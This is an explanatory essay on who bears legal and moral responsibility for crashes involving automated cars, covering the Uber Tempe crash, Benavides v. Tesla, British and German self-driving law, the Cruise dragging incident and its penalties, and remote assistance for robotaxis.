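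After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, removed the pause, and kept Volvo's braking on. In Uber's simulation, its newer software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 kilometres an hour, so the result doesn't prove it could have safely removed the pause at the speeds it used in Tempe.

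Arizona didn't require companies to apply before testing automated cars. The governor's order of 1 March 2018 required a written statement about safety, but only for cars with nobody inside, so Uber didn't have to submit one. Federal regulators asked developers for voluntary safety self-assessments, but only 16 developers had submitted one by the time of the NTSB's report, while 62 held testing permits in California. The NTSB recommended that Arizona make developers explain in advance how they would deal with inattentive operators. Such a rule would have forced Uber to consider the problem before the fatal crash, though a company could write a good plan and not follow it, as Uber did with its drug-testing policy.

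Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe. Punishing one of them might have made the others more careful for a while, but the company's changes protected pedestrians from lapses by any operator, including those trying hard to concentrate.

### Causal models of the crash

Asking who could have prevented the crash is a question about causes, and computer scientists have tried to make it exact. Kacianka (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, uses structural causal models, which represent each possible cause as a variable and use equations to show what depends on what. In the simplest version, the car avoids the pedestrian (*T*) if the software acts (*S*), the emergency brake acts (*E*), or the driver acts (*D*):

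*T* = *S* or *E* or *D*

All three conditions were false in the crash, and making any one of them true would have prevented it. Software can't be accountable, so the candidates are Uber, Volvo and the driver. Kacianka rules out Volvo because Uber could always disable Volvo's brake.

Who is accountable depends on the car's design. If the driver can take over at any time, or if the driver's commands pass through the software, the driver and Uber both affect the outcome, and it is unclear which of them is accountable. If the driver has no influence, *D* drops out of the equation and only Uber is left. Accountability is clearest in this design, but Kacianka notes that a manufacturer might prefer to keep a human in the loop, since the system can then make wrong decisions "without clear accountability of the manufacturer".

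It also depends on what accountability means. The political scientist Staffan Lindberg defines it as a relation in which someone can demand an explanation from an agent and punish the agent for failing to give one. To apply this definition, Kacianka looks for a clear causal chain from one agent to the crash, which the first two designs don't provide. RACI, a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed in an organisation, doesn't fit any of the designs, because there is no time to consult anyone before a car brakes. A definition from psychology requires only that people expect someone to evaluate their conduct. By that standard, Uber's operators were probably not very accountable even before the crash, because hardly anyone watched the recordings.

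Kacianka's equations wrongly use one variable for both Uber's software avoiding the pedestrian and Uber disabling Volvo's brake, so whenever Uber disables the brake in the model, its software also prevents the crash. In Tempe, Uber disabled the brake and its software failed. Using two variables fixes this. If *V* means that Volvo supplied a working brake and *B* means that Uber disabled it, then *E* = *V* and not *B*. On the night of the crash, *V* and *B* were true, while *S* and *D* were false. Making *S* or *D* true, or *B* false, would have prevented the crash, but changing *V* would not. The driver (*D*) was therefore a cause, Uber was a cause in two ways (*S* and *B*), and Volvo (*V*) was not a cause.

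Even then, the model only identifies causes. It does not account for how long each party had to act, which was a few seconds for the operator and months for Uber.

The results also depend on the accuracy of the facts supplied. Kacianka and Pretschner (2018), in *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, modelled the crash before the investigation was over and made assumptions about the missing facts. If the driver could have seen Herzberg and stopped, then under Lindberg's definition the driver was accountable for the car's chassis and Uber for its AI. If the car's sensors could have detected her but the driver could not, the driver was no longer accountable. An adapted version of RACI identified Uber as accountable. The NTSB later found that an attentive driver could probably have reacted in time, which supports the first assumption.

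### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami had to divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019, a man was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

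The driver admitted fault but said he had trusted the technology too much. He had settled with the victims separately, so the trial was about Tesla's liability. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, did too little to check that they were watching the road, and promoted it in ways that encouraged them to rely on it. Tesla replied that the driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that no car available at the time could have prevented the crash.

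Tesla had sent drivers mixed messages for years. Elish quotes Elon Musk saying in 2015 that the system was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", even as he insisted that drivers keep their hands on the wheel. After an earlier fatal crash in Florida, the NTSB had recommended in 2017 that six manufacturers, including Tesla, better detect whether drivers were paying attention. It later faulted Autopilot's design in another crash, according to E&E News' *Feds*. Tesla responded that drivers who used Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance" and that it had changed the timing of its hands-on warnings. After a different Tesla crash, the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, criticised both sellers and drivers. CollisionWeek's *NTSB says Tesla crash investigation demonstrates limitations todays ADAS systems* (2020) quotes him as saying that anyone selling a car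 with driver assistance is "not selling a self-driving car", and that every driver must stay engaged.

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The company therefore owed about $243 million. In February 2026, the judge refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

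One verdict doesn't establish how juries in general will treat driver assistance. Two California juries had found for Tesla in 2023 in cases over other Autopilot crashes.

### How people divide the blame

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers et al., 2022) found in experiments that participants also mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash. This is close to what Elish's argument would predict.

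*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) asked people about hypothetical cars in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both did, they blamed the machine less. The Tempe and Key Largo crashes both resemble the second situation. But participants read short descriptions that told them little about a car's design, while the Miami jury heard about it for weeks.

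Drivers can find it hard to tell what their cars require of them. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 American owners of cars with driver assistance, 12 of whom drove Teslas. One complained that the car "dumps me out of autopilot whenever things get slightly confusing". Another found it exhausting to be constantly ready to grab the wheel, but said that on the motorway "you can sing and dance and eat dinner", as long as you hold the wheel and look at the road.

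One interviewee had read that Tesla blamed a crash on a driver who had chosen the shortest following distance. She used the same setting because other drivers cut in front of her when she left a bigger gap. She was the only Tesla owner in the study who could get her car's data logs, because of California's privacy law. Without such a right, a driver may have to rely on the manufacturer for evidence about its own product. The sample was small and mostly male, and the study didn't measure blame, but it does show why responsibility can seem unclear to the driver.

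### Why operators still deserve blame

The Tempe operator's job was to supervise the car, and she knew that a pedestrian's life might depend on her doing it. The driver in Key Largo could have left his phone on the floor until he stopped. If courts excused people like them because automation makes everyone inattentive, other drivers would have less reason to watch the road. Elish also accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable.

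This argument is strongest for deliberate choices. The threat of punishment can persuade someone to put a phone away, but it does much less for someone who is looking at the road and has gradually stopped paying attention. The threat also works poorly if nobody is checking. Uber's operators could already lose their jobs for using a phone at the wheel, and at least 18 of them did it anyway.

Blaming the operator doesn't require blaming the company less. The Tempe operator could be fully to blame for watching her phone, and Uber fully to blame for relying on her without checking. Moral blame has no fixed total to divide between them, though it can seem to because a jury that divides fault has to make the shares add up to 100%.

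In both Tempe and Key Largo, a distracted person neglected a clear duty, and a company had relied too heavily on that person's attention. The companies fared very differently, partly because different institutions examined them. The NTSB investigated Uber thoroughly, but it doesn't assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors could seek punishment but charged only the operator. Tesla had to defend its design and marketing before a jury because Angulo and the Benavides family took the case to trial. Herzberg's family had every right to settle, but the public then lost its best chance to see Uber answer for its decisions in court.

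## Responsibility for self-driving cars in British and German law

When Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, Arizona had few rules on who was responsible for a self-driving car. Britain and Germany have legislated before such cars are common on their roads. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides responsibility between a company, the person in the driving seat and, when nobody is in charge of the car, a licensed operator. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to cover automated cars with a driver, and in 2021 to cover driverless ones.

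The British Act grew out of a review by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that recommend law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland. Their final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), made 75 recommendations, and most of the Act stems from them, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). The barrister Lucy McCormick saw the proposals as shifting the main focus of accountability away from the human driver and towards systems of safety assurance (McCormick (2022), in *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report*).

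### Which cars count as self-driving

Under the British Act, responsibility shifts away from the driver only if the Secretary of State for Transport has authorised the car, which must first pass the self-driving test. To pass, the car must have a feature that is designed to let it travel autonomously and that enables it to do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The nurse's Level 2 car could never pass, however well it steered, so she would remain its driver. The test also depends on place and circumstances, so a feature might pass on a dry motorway but fail in a town centre.

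The Law Commissions based this test on a distinction between monitoring and receptivity. Someone can respond to a takeover request without watching the road, just as they can notice a fire alarm without watching it. The resulting threshold doesn't match any SAE level. Level 3 also requires the person to react to an evident malfunction such as a burst tyre, which the Law Commissions thought too much to ask. Even attentive drivers handle burst tyres badly, and 612 people died in crashes involving them in the United States in 2019. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone to answer a takeover request, but a car that does can still pass the British test.

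The Secretary of State must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles when judging safety. Ministers must frame these principles so that authorised cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make British roads safer overall. The Law Commissions had consulted on three standards, found opinion divided, and recommended leaving the choice to ministers. A draft statement in the government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) would require cars to be as safe as careful and competent drivers. The government argues that this standard is already above the average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, and that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard.

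"Careful and competent" isn't very well defined. The draft offers ten principles, mostly describing behaviour, such as responding to hazards proactively and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority's more concrete idea is a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British government rejected a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet it. That is a good reason for now, but the lack of a target gives companies more room to argue about whether a particular car fell short.

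### The company that answers for the driving

Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, which can be the manufacturer, a software developer or a joint venture between them. This entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. It must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to do the job, and its name goes on a public register. This deals with the problem of many hands, because investigators know whom to question before they find out which supplier wrote the faulty code.

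A car commits a "traffic infraction" if, while driving itself, it does something that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a human were in control. The Secretary of State can then order the company to prevent similar infractions, make it compensate other road users, or fine it. The government can also suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. None of this requires proof that anyone at the company was careless. But the Secretary of State has no duty to use these powers, so an injured cyclist can't insist on it.

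### The user-in-charge

Some authorised features need a person who can take over. While such a feature is driving, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and is not guilty of offences arising from the way the car drives, such as running a red light. The immunity extends to the moments after the person takes the wheel, provided the offence results from something the car did beforehand and not also from the person's failure to drive carefully and competently.

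The user-in-charge keeps the duties that have little to do with steering or watching the road. According to the Department for Transport, they must have a licence, be sober and awake, and stay in the driving seat. They must also insure the car, check that it is roadworthy and its load is secure, and see that children wear seatbelts. They can still be prosecuted for unpaid tolls, and for where the car is parked if they chose to get out and leave it there. Anyone who tampers with the car so that it drives itself outside its authorised conditions also loses the immunity.

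A user-in-charge will be able to read email on the car's built-in screen, which switches off when they need to take over driving, but not on a handheld phone. The Law Commissions recommended this restriction until there is better evidence of how people respond to takeover requests.

British law calls such a request a transition demand. The Act requires the government to make rules ensuring, as far as reasonably practicable, that anyone who could legally be in charge, including a deaf person, can perceive the demand. The person must have enough time to prepare and take control, and the car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime. The car must then signal that the time is up, and handle the situation safely if the person still hasn't responded.

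The Act doesn't specify how long the person gets to take over driving. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least 10 seconds, which has become an unofficial international benchmark. The Department for Transport asked in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) whether Britain should set its own minimum, and whether people need training to be a user-in-charge. A draft UN regulation on automated driving lets the manufacturer choose the period, but requires it to justify the choice.

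### Journeys with nobody in charge

A driverless taxi or delivery van has no user-in-charge. It still needs an authorised self-driving entity, and a licensed operator must also oversee the journey, with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The same firm can be both the entity and the operator. The Department for Transport compares the operator's role to running a bus company. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight will be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

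An operator's staff can help a car from a distance, for instance by checking its cameras and approving a slow manoeuvre onto the pavement to let an ambulance past. But the Law Commissions concluded that a car isn't driving itself if it depends on a remote employee to steer or brake, or to watch for emergencies. Otherwise a company could have called a car self-driving while relying on someone in an office to supervise it, who would be as prone to inattention as a supervisor in the driving seat.

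### Safety information and no-blame inspectors

The regulator will depend heavily on what companies disclose about their own cars. The Law Commissions found that existing offences, including fraud and corporate manslaughter, left gaps. The Act therefore makes it a crime for a company to give false or misleading safety information or to withhold information it must provide. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. A company can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions.

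Companies can't go to prison, so the Act also makes individuals liable. Senior managers commit the offence if they consented to it or connived at it. The rules can also require a company to nominate someone to be responsible for its safety information, and that person is guilty too unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions. The nominee resembles the safety manager who signs for a car's weaknesses without any power to delay its launch. The nominee has some protection because nobody can be nominated without consenting, and the offence concerns the honesty of the information rather than the decision to launch. A junior employee might still consent under pressure to a role that brings legal risk but little authority.

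After a crash, inspectors can enter premises and demand evidence to find the cause, but their purpose is not to establish blame or liability. They publish non-binding recommendations, while the regulator conducts its own inquiries and handles penalties. The hope is that engineers will speak more openly to someone who isn't trying to punish them, as they do in Britain's air, rail and marine accident investigations. The Secretary of State appoints the inspectors, who are civil servants, and also authorises the cars, so an early test of the inspectors' independence will be whether they criticise an authorisation.

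The Act also addresses the nurse's problem, although her car isn't self-driving. Businesses will commit an offence if they market driver assistance in a way that could confuse people into thinking they needn't watch the road.

### Implementation at the end of 2026

Most of the British scheme is not yet operating. The Secretary of State can't authorise any car until Parliament has approved the safety principles. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the government would present them in 2027. Nobody in Britain can therefore be a user-in-charge yet, and anyone behind the wheel of a car that steers itself is still its driver.

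The consultation on the principles ran from June to September 2026. The wider call for evidence, covering transition demands, sanctions and investigations, closed in March. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full regime working in the second half of 2027. That leaves little time, because much of the detail, including the rules on transition demands, still has to go into regulations.

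Wayve and Uber have launched a supervised taxi service in London (Wilson, 2026, *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi*), and Baidu and Lyft began testing there in July, according to FleetPoint's *Autonomous Vehicles Archives*. After MPs debated the safety of automated vehicles in November, the IMI, a professional body for the motor trade, called for mandatory competence standards for the technicians who work on them (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*). A badly aligned sensor could make a good system fail, but the Act covers mechanics in much less detail than companies and users.

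### Germany's driver and technical supervisor

Under Germany's 2017 rules, anyone who activates and uses a highly or fully automated driving function is still the driver, even with no hands on the wheel (Road Traffic Act, section 1a). Section 1b lets the driver turn away from the traffic and the controls, but they must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. They must take over without undue delay when the car signals them to, or when they realise, or "obvious circumstances" should make them realise, that the conditions for using the function no longer hold.

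It is unclear what counts as obvious. The Law Commissions say that members of Germany's upper house gave important road signs and bad weather as examples, but point out that someone who isn't concentrating will probably miss a sign. These national duties matter a great deal to the person in the driver's seat because the EU's AI Act barely applies to cars directly.

The 2021 rules apply to vehicles that need no driver within an approved operating area. Instead, each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a human who can switch off the autonomous function and approve manoeuvres remotely. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. If the vehicle can't go on without breaking a traffic rule, perhaps because a fallen tree blocks its lane, it must stop safely, suggest a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre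 only if it wouldn't endanger anyone. The vehicle must also reject any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would put people at risk.

The manufacturer must assess the system's risks, show the authorities that its electronics and radio links are secure, declare that the vehicle meets the legal requirements, and offer training to the people who will operate it. The keeper, roughly the person or business that runs the vehicle and bears its costs, must maintain it and make sure someone performs the supervisor's tasks. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and an authority under state law approves the area where it operates.

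### A slow takeover under both laws

Suppose an accountant is reading email on the built-in screen while his car drives him along a dual carriageway at 80 kilometres an hour. The car detects flooding that it can't handle, switches off the screen and gives him ten seconds to take over, during which it would cover about 220 metres if it didn't slow down. He is slow to react, and the car seriously injures a cyclist. Assume that in Britain the Act is fully in force and that in Germany the car falls under the 2017 rules.

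| When the car hits the cyclist | Accountant's position in Britain | Accountant's position in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| After 6 seconds, with the car still driving | Immune | Could be guilty if 6 seconds was an undue delay |
| After 8 seconds, just after he has taken the wheel | Immune if the car caused the danger and he then drove carefully and competently | Could be guilty if he took over too late or drove carelessly |
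| After 14 seconds, with nobody at the wheel | No immunity, unless the car failed to deal safely with his lack of response | Probably delayed too long, but the delay must have caused the injury |

In the first British case, the company answers to the regulator. The car was supposed to drive safely until the ten seconds were up, and it committed an infraction if a human driver would have committed an offence by hitting the cyclist. The accountant's slowness doesn't matter because he still had four seconds left.

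The third case is harder. Once the ten seconds have passed, the accountant is responsible for the driving whether or not he has touched the wheel. Losing the immunity doesn't make him guilty, though. A prosecutor still has to prove that doing nothing amounted to an offence such as careless or dangerous driving.

The accountant also regains his immunity if the collision happened because the car failed to deal safely with his lack of response. The Law Commissions expected the car to at least stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. If it instead drove on and hit a cyclist it should have detected, he has a good argument for immunity. His legal risk is greatest if the car did everything the rules required and still hit the cyclist.

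The outcome would therefore depend on the car's records, which would need to show when the demand began, whether the accountant could perceive it, when he took control, and what the car was doing throughout. He must prove that he was the user-in-charge and that his time hadn't run out. If he argues instead that the car failed to deal safely with his lack of response, he only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove that claim beyond reasonable doubt. But the company will hold most of the evidence, and it has its own reasons to want the driver blamed.

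The regulator could also act against the company in the third case, since under the Act the accountant's guilt doesn't excuse how the car behaved. If the company's trials had shown that one user in ten took longer than ten seconds, and it left this out of information it had to provide, the omission could be a crime. Because the cyclist was injured, those responsible could face the 14-year maximum sentence. If the company had disclosed the figure and the government had authorised the car anyway, the government would face harder questions than the company.

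In Germany, the accountant is the driver in all three cases. He could face prosecution for negligently causing bodily harm, and the court would ask whether he took over without undue delay and whether a prompt response would have saved the cyclist. Being allowed to look away protects him from the charge that he should have been watching the road all along, but less so if the flooding was obvious before the car reacted to it. German cars must record when control changes hands, when the system prompts the driver to take over, and when a fault occurs, so the court should at least have reliable times.

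German criminal law doesn't apply to companies, although individual engineers or managers could be prosecuted for negligence and the company could be fined. The Federal Motor Transport Authority could act against an unsafe model, but the 2017 rules don't make a company responsible for each car's driving, as British law does.

Under the 2021 rules, the accountant would be only a passenger. The vehicle would have to stop safely by itself when it reached the flood, so a supervisor who responded slowly would normally delay the journey without endangering anyone. A supervisor who approved a dangerous manoeuvre, or ignored a signal to switch the system off, could still be negligent. In either country, an insurer or the vehicle's keeper may compensate the cyclist even if nobody is convicted.

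### Where each law relies on a person

Germany's 2017 rules are closest to the human-in-the-loop model. The driver may look away but is still the driver, and the duty to notice obvious circumstances keeps them partly on the loop. The 2021 rules are mostly systemic. They place duties on the manufacturer and keeper, and require official approval for both the vehicle and the area where it operates. The technical supervisor is in the loop, but is better placed than most overseers because the vehicle has already stopped and sent the relevant data with a specific question.

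The British Act is also mainly systemic. It forbids the government from authorising a car that needs constant human supervision. The user-in-charge is out of the loop until a transition demand sounds, and then has a short time to take control. This handover is the part of the Act most open to challenge from the evidence on human supervision. The draft safety principles don't cover it, but the government says it will deal with the safety of handovers elsewhere in the framework.

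The user-in-charge can be prosecuted for how the car drives once the time to take over runs out, while the Act's offences for companies mainly concern information and unlicensed use. If an honest company's authorised car kills a cyclist, the regulator may fine the company, but there may be nobody to prosecute. Older offences such as corporate manslaughter still exist but have gaps.

### Objections to the user-in-charge

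Some respondents to the Law Commissions thought that people would need much more than ten seconds' notice to take over a moving car safely, because of fatigue and loss of skill. Experiments on takeovers give this view some support. The Law Commissions replied that the evidence was too uncertain to set a notice period in law. They wanted each company to show that its own notice period was long enough, and to disclose how often people were likely to miss the demand to take over.

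A substantial minority thought that a car shouldn't count as self-driving unless it could pull out of the traffic and stop safely when its user failed to respond. The Law Commissions considered this unrealistic. Some British motorways have no hard shoulder, so even a human driver can't always get out of a live lane, and insisting on this ability might delay useful technology. They preferred both to make the user responsible once the time to respond ends and to require the car to reduce the risk.

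A user who has fainted or never noticed the alarm will not take over, so the cyclist's safety then depends on how well the car stops.

Rules in France and proposals in Australia expect the user to react to emergency vehicles without a request from the car, much as Germany expects a reaction to obvious circumstances. The Law Commissions had "grave reservations" about all three approaches. They feared that lists of events requiring a reaction would reflect what the software couldn't do rather than what an inattentive person could, and that companies could use them to blame users for the system's failures. The motor industry's trade body agreed in principle but asked whether a user should respond to a small fire inside the car. The Law Commissions accepted that the user should, since dealing with a fire isn't part of driving.

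This guards well against the danger of a moral crumple zone, at least until the demand sounds. After that, the user's protection depends on the length of the transition period. If regulators approve a period that suits the typical user, slower people will lose their immunity while they are still working out what is happening on the road.

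## Responsibility for driverless taxi services in the United States

The United States has thousands of driverless taxis but no national operator licence like the one Britain will require for every journey with nobody in charge of the car. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reported that in February 2026 it had about 3,000 vehicles and was providing more than 400,000 rides a week (Waymo, 2026). When one of these cars hurts someone, there is no driver to question or prosecute, so investigators have to rely largely on what the company tells them.

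### Federal and state roles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, can investigate defects and require manufacturers to recall vehicles. A robotaxi recall often means a software update. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the robotaxi company Cruise, the rule in 2023 required a company to report such a crash within a day of learning about it, update the report on the tenth day, and send further updates if it received important new information.

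States control driver licensing, traffic rules and most questions of liability. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deploying automated vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission approves commercial passenger services.

Traffic law usually assumes that a car has a driver, so some states have named a substitute. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for the purposes of traffic law, while Florida treats the system itself as the operator. Because software can't pay a fine or appear before a judge, someone in Florida still has to determine which company is responsible for it.

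### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but could not avoid her, and she ended up underneath it. It stopped, then moved again and dragged her about six metres.

Cruise explained that the software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact and pulled forward. Moving out of traffic after a minor collision is usually sensible, but a human driver would probably have got out to look for the pedestrian first. Cruise had remote staff, but according to Fortune (2024), even an exhaustive internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw that evening.

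The next day, Cruise gave NHTSA a video that showed the dragging. The written report it filed later that day did not mention that the car had moved again, and neither did its ten-day report. Cruise first described the dragging in a crash report on 3 November, a month after the crash. NHTSA maintained that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed both earlier reports.

The dispute with California was about whether Cruise had shown regulators video of the dragging. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV acted after claims that Cruise had paused the recording before that point. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that Cruise had initially thought it had shown the regulators the relevant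 footage, but it also criticised the company's "poor leadership", mistakes in judgment and "us versus them" attitude to regulators (Fortune, 2024).

| Who acted | Consequence for Cruise | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Loss of its driverless permits, from 24 October 2023 | Danger to the public and the alleged misrepresentation of the crash |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 fine | Incomplete information about the crash |
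| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting | Crash reports that left out the dragging |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine | A false record submitted to NHTSA |

The dates and amounts come partly from Luu, a programmer who condensed the Quinn Emanuel report, and from EVMagz's *NHTSA Fines General Motors’ Cruise $1.5 Million for Crash Reporting Violations*. The criminal fine was part of a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge while a company keeps to agreed terms (Claims Journal, 2024).

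The three financial penalties total about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise told regulators or failed to tell them. IMPO's *Cruise to Pay $1.5M Penalty After Failing to Fully Report Crash* notes that the software fault led to a recall of all 950 cars. Prosecutors charged Cruise itself, whereas in Tempe they had charged only the operator. Cruise also replaced the managers whom Quinn Emanuel had criticised.

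There is good reason to punish concealment more heavily than an honestly reported fault. Companies would report less if every report brought a large fine, and regulators can't fix a problem they don't know about. But a company could then design its software carelessly, describe the resulting crash accurately, and face only a recall.

Luu thinks the behaviour that Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal in technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most. If so, replacing one company's managers would not solve the wider problem.

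NHTSA used its order to try to change how Cruise worked. Every 90 days the company had to report its mileage by postal area, important software updates and known traffic violations, including those police had not ticketed. It also had to report which safety benchmarks it used to decide whether to expand or shrink its service. This was demanding systemic oversight, but it applied to only one company and only briefly. The order took effect in September 2024, and in February 2025 Cruise announced that its taxi service would not return. General Motors kept the technology for driver assistance in private cars.

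### What a remote assistant does

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the workers who assist their vehicles remotely. At Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, these workers give information and advice, and the truck acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Waymo described a similar process in more detail in its letter to the senator.

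If a Waymo taxi comes up behind a delivery lorry blocking a narrow street, its software may be unable to determine whether the lorry is about to leave, in which case it sends a request for help. Waymo's system matches the request with an available worker who has the right training. After looking at the scene, the worker might suggest a path around the lorry. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect and can follow it, delay it or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waits for a cyclist to pass before taking the suggested route. The worker then returns to a pool and may help a different car next.

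The car keeps control throughout, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. Other requests are simpler, such as checking whether a passenger has left or the car needs cleaning.

Waymo's remote assistants are in the loop for decisions on which the car requests help, because their answers can change what it does next. They are not on the loop, since they don't monitor its driving. The car can reject their answers, whereas a person in the loop can usually overrule the automated system, as a loan officer can overrule a credit score.

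If every other option fails, Tesla's remote staff can take direct control of a vehicle that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour (16 kilometres an hour). Tesla describes this as a rare last resort to avoid waiting for someone to collect a stranded car.

Specially trained Waymo workers can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo had never used this tool outside training when it wrote to Markey. California's rules define a remote driver as someone who performs any part of the driving task in real time, which could arguably include a worker using the tool.

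### What the companies disclosed

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay in the connection | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | Yes, at low speed as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median of 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad | No, apart from the unused shoulder tool |
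| Zoox | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst | No |

The delay figures for May Mobility and Zoox come from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which compares the companies' answers. It objects to Waymo's use of workers in the Philippines, who make up about half of the company's remote assistants and hold local driving licences, not American ones. The report also stresses that messages take longer to reach them.

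The licensing objection seems stronger than the one about delay. Waymo says the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, so an extra tenth of a second in each direction hardly matters if the car is still driving itself, though it would matter much more if the worker were steering. Someone who has never driven in the United States might misread an American road sign however fast the connection is. Waymo replies that it trains these workers on local road rules and reserves emergencies for a team based in the United States.

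Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, or roughly one for every 43 vehicles. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo argued that this figure would reveal trade secrets and was not a good measure of how well its cars drive. The second point is reasonable, since a cautious car might request help it didn't need. But without the figure, nobody outside the company can tell how heavy the assistants' workload is or whether 70 people are enough.

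Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That safeguard should work best when the car can check the advice itself, for instance by detecting a cyclist in the suggested path. It offers less protection when the advice concerns something the car can't interpret, such as whether a sign applies.

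The assistant could end up as a moral crumple zone even though they are nowhere near the car. Waymo measures assistants partly by how quickly they handle requests. After a mistake, it immediately withdraws their certification until they have retrained. This is sensible if the worker was careless, but it won't help if the screen was unclear or the software sent them the wrong question.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the issue is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Crootof and colleagues similarly argue that regulators should set standards for the human and the machine as a pair. Miller (2026), in *Normalize talking about the human–AV partnership*, objects to critics treating Waymo's testimony about its Philippine staff as a shameful admission. Koopman and Miller are both partly right. Remote help is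 not scandalous, but a regulator can't judge the pair without knowing how often the human takes part.

### California's new permit rules

For years, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke the permit of a company that broke its rules. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV wanted something less drastic, so it had to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

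California's DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that let it limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or hours, keep its cars off the road in certain weather, or require a person in the vehicle. A company must now test in stages, first with a safety driver and then without one, before it applies to run a commercial service. For cars, each stage requires 50,000 miles. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)).

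Companies must report system failures. They must also report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a human has to move it, including how long the car was there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Previously, the DMV learned about stuck cars only from the news and social media.

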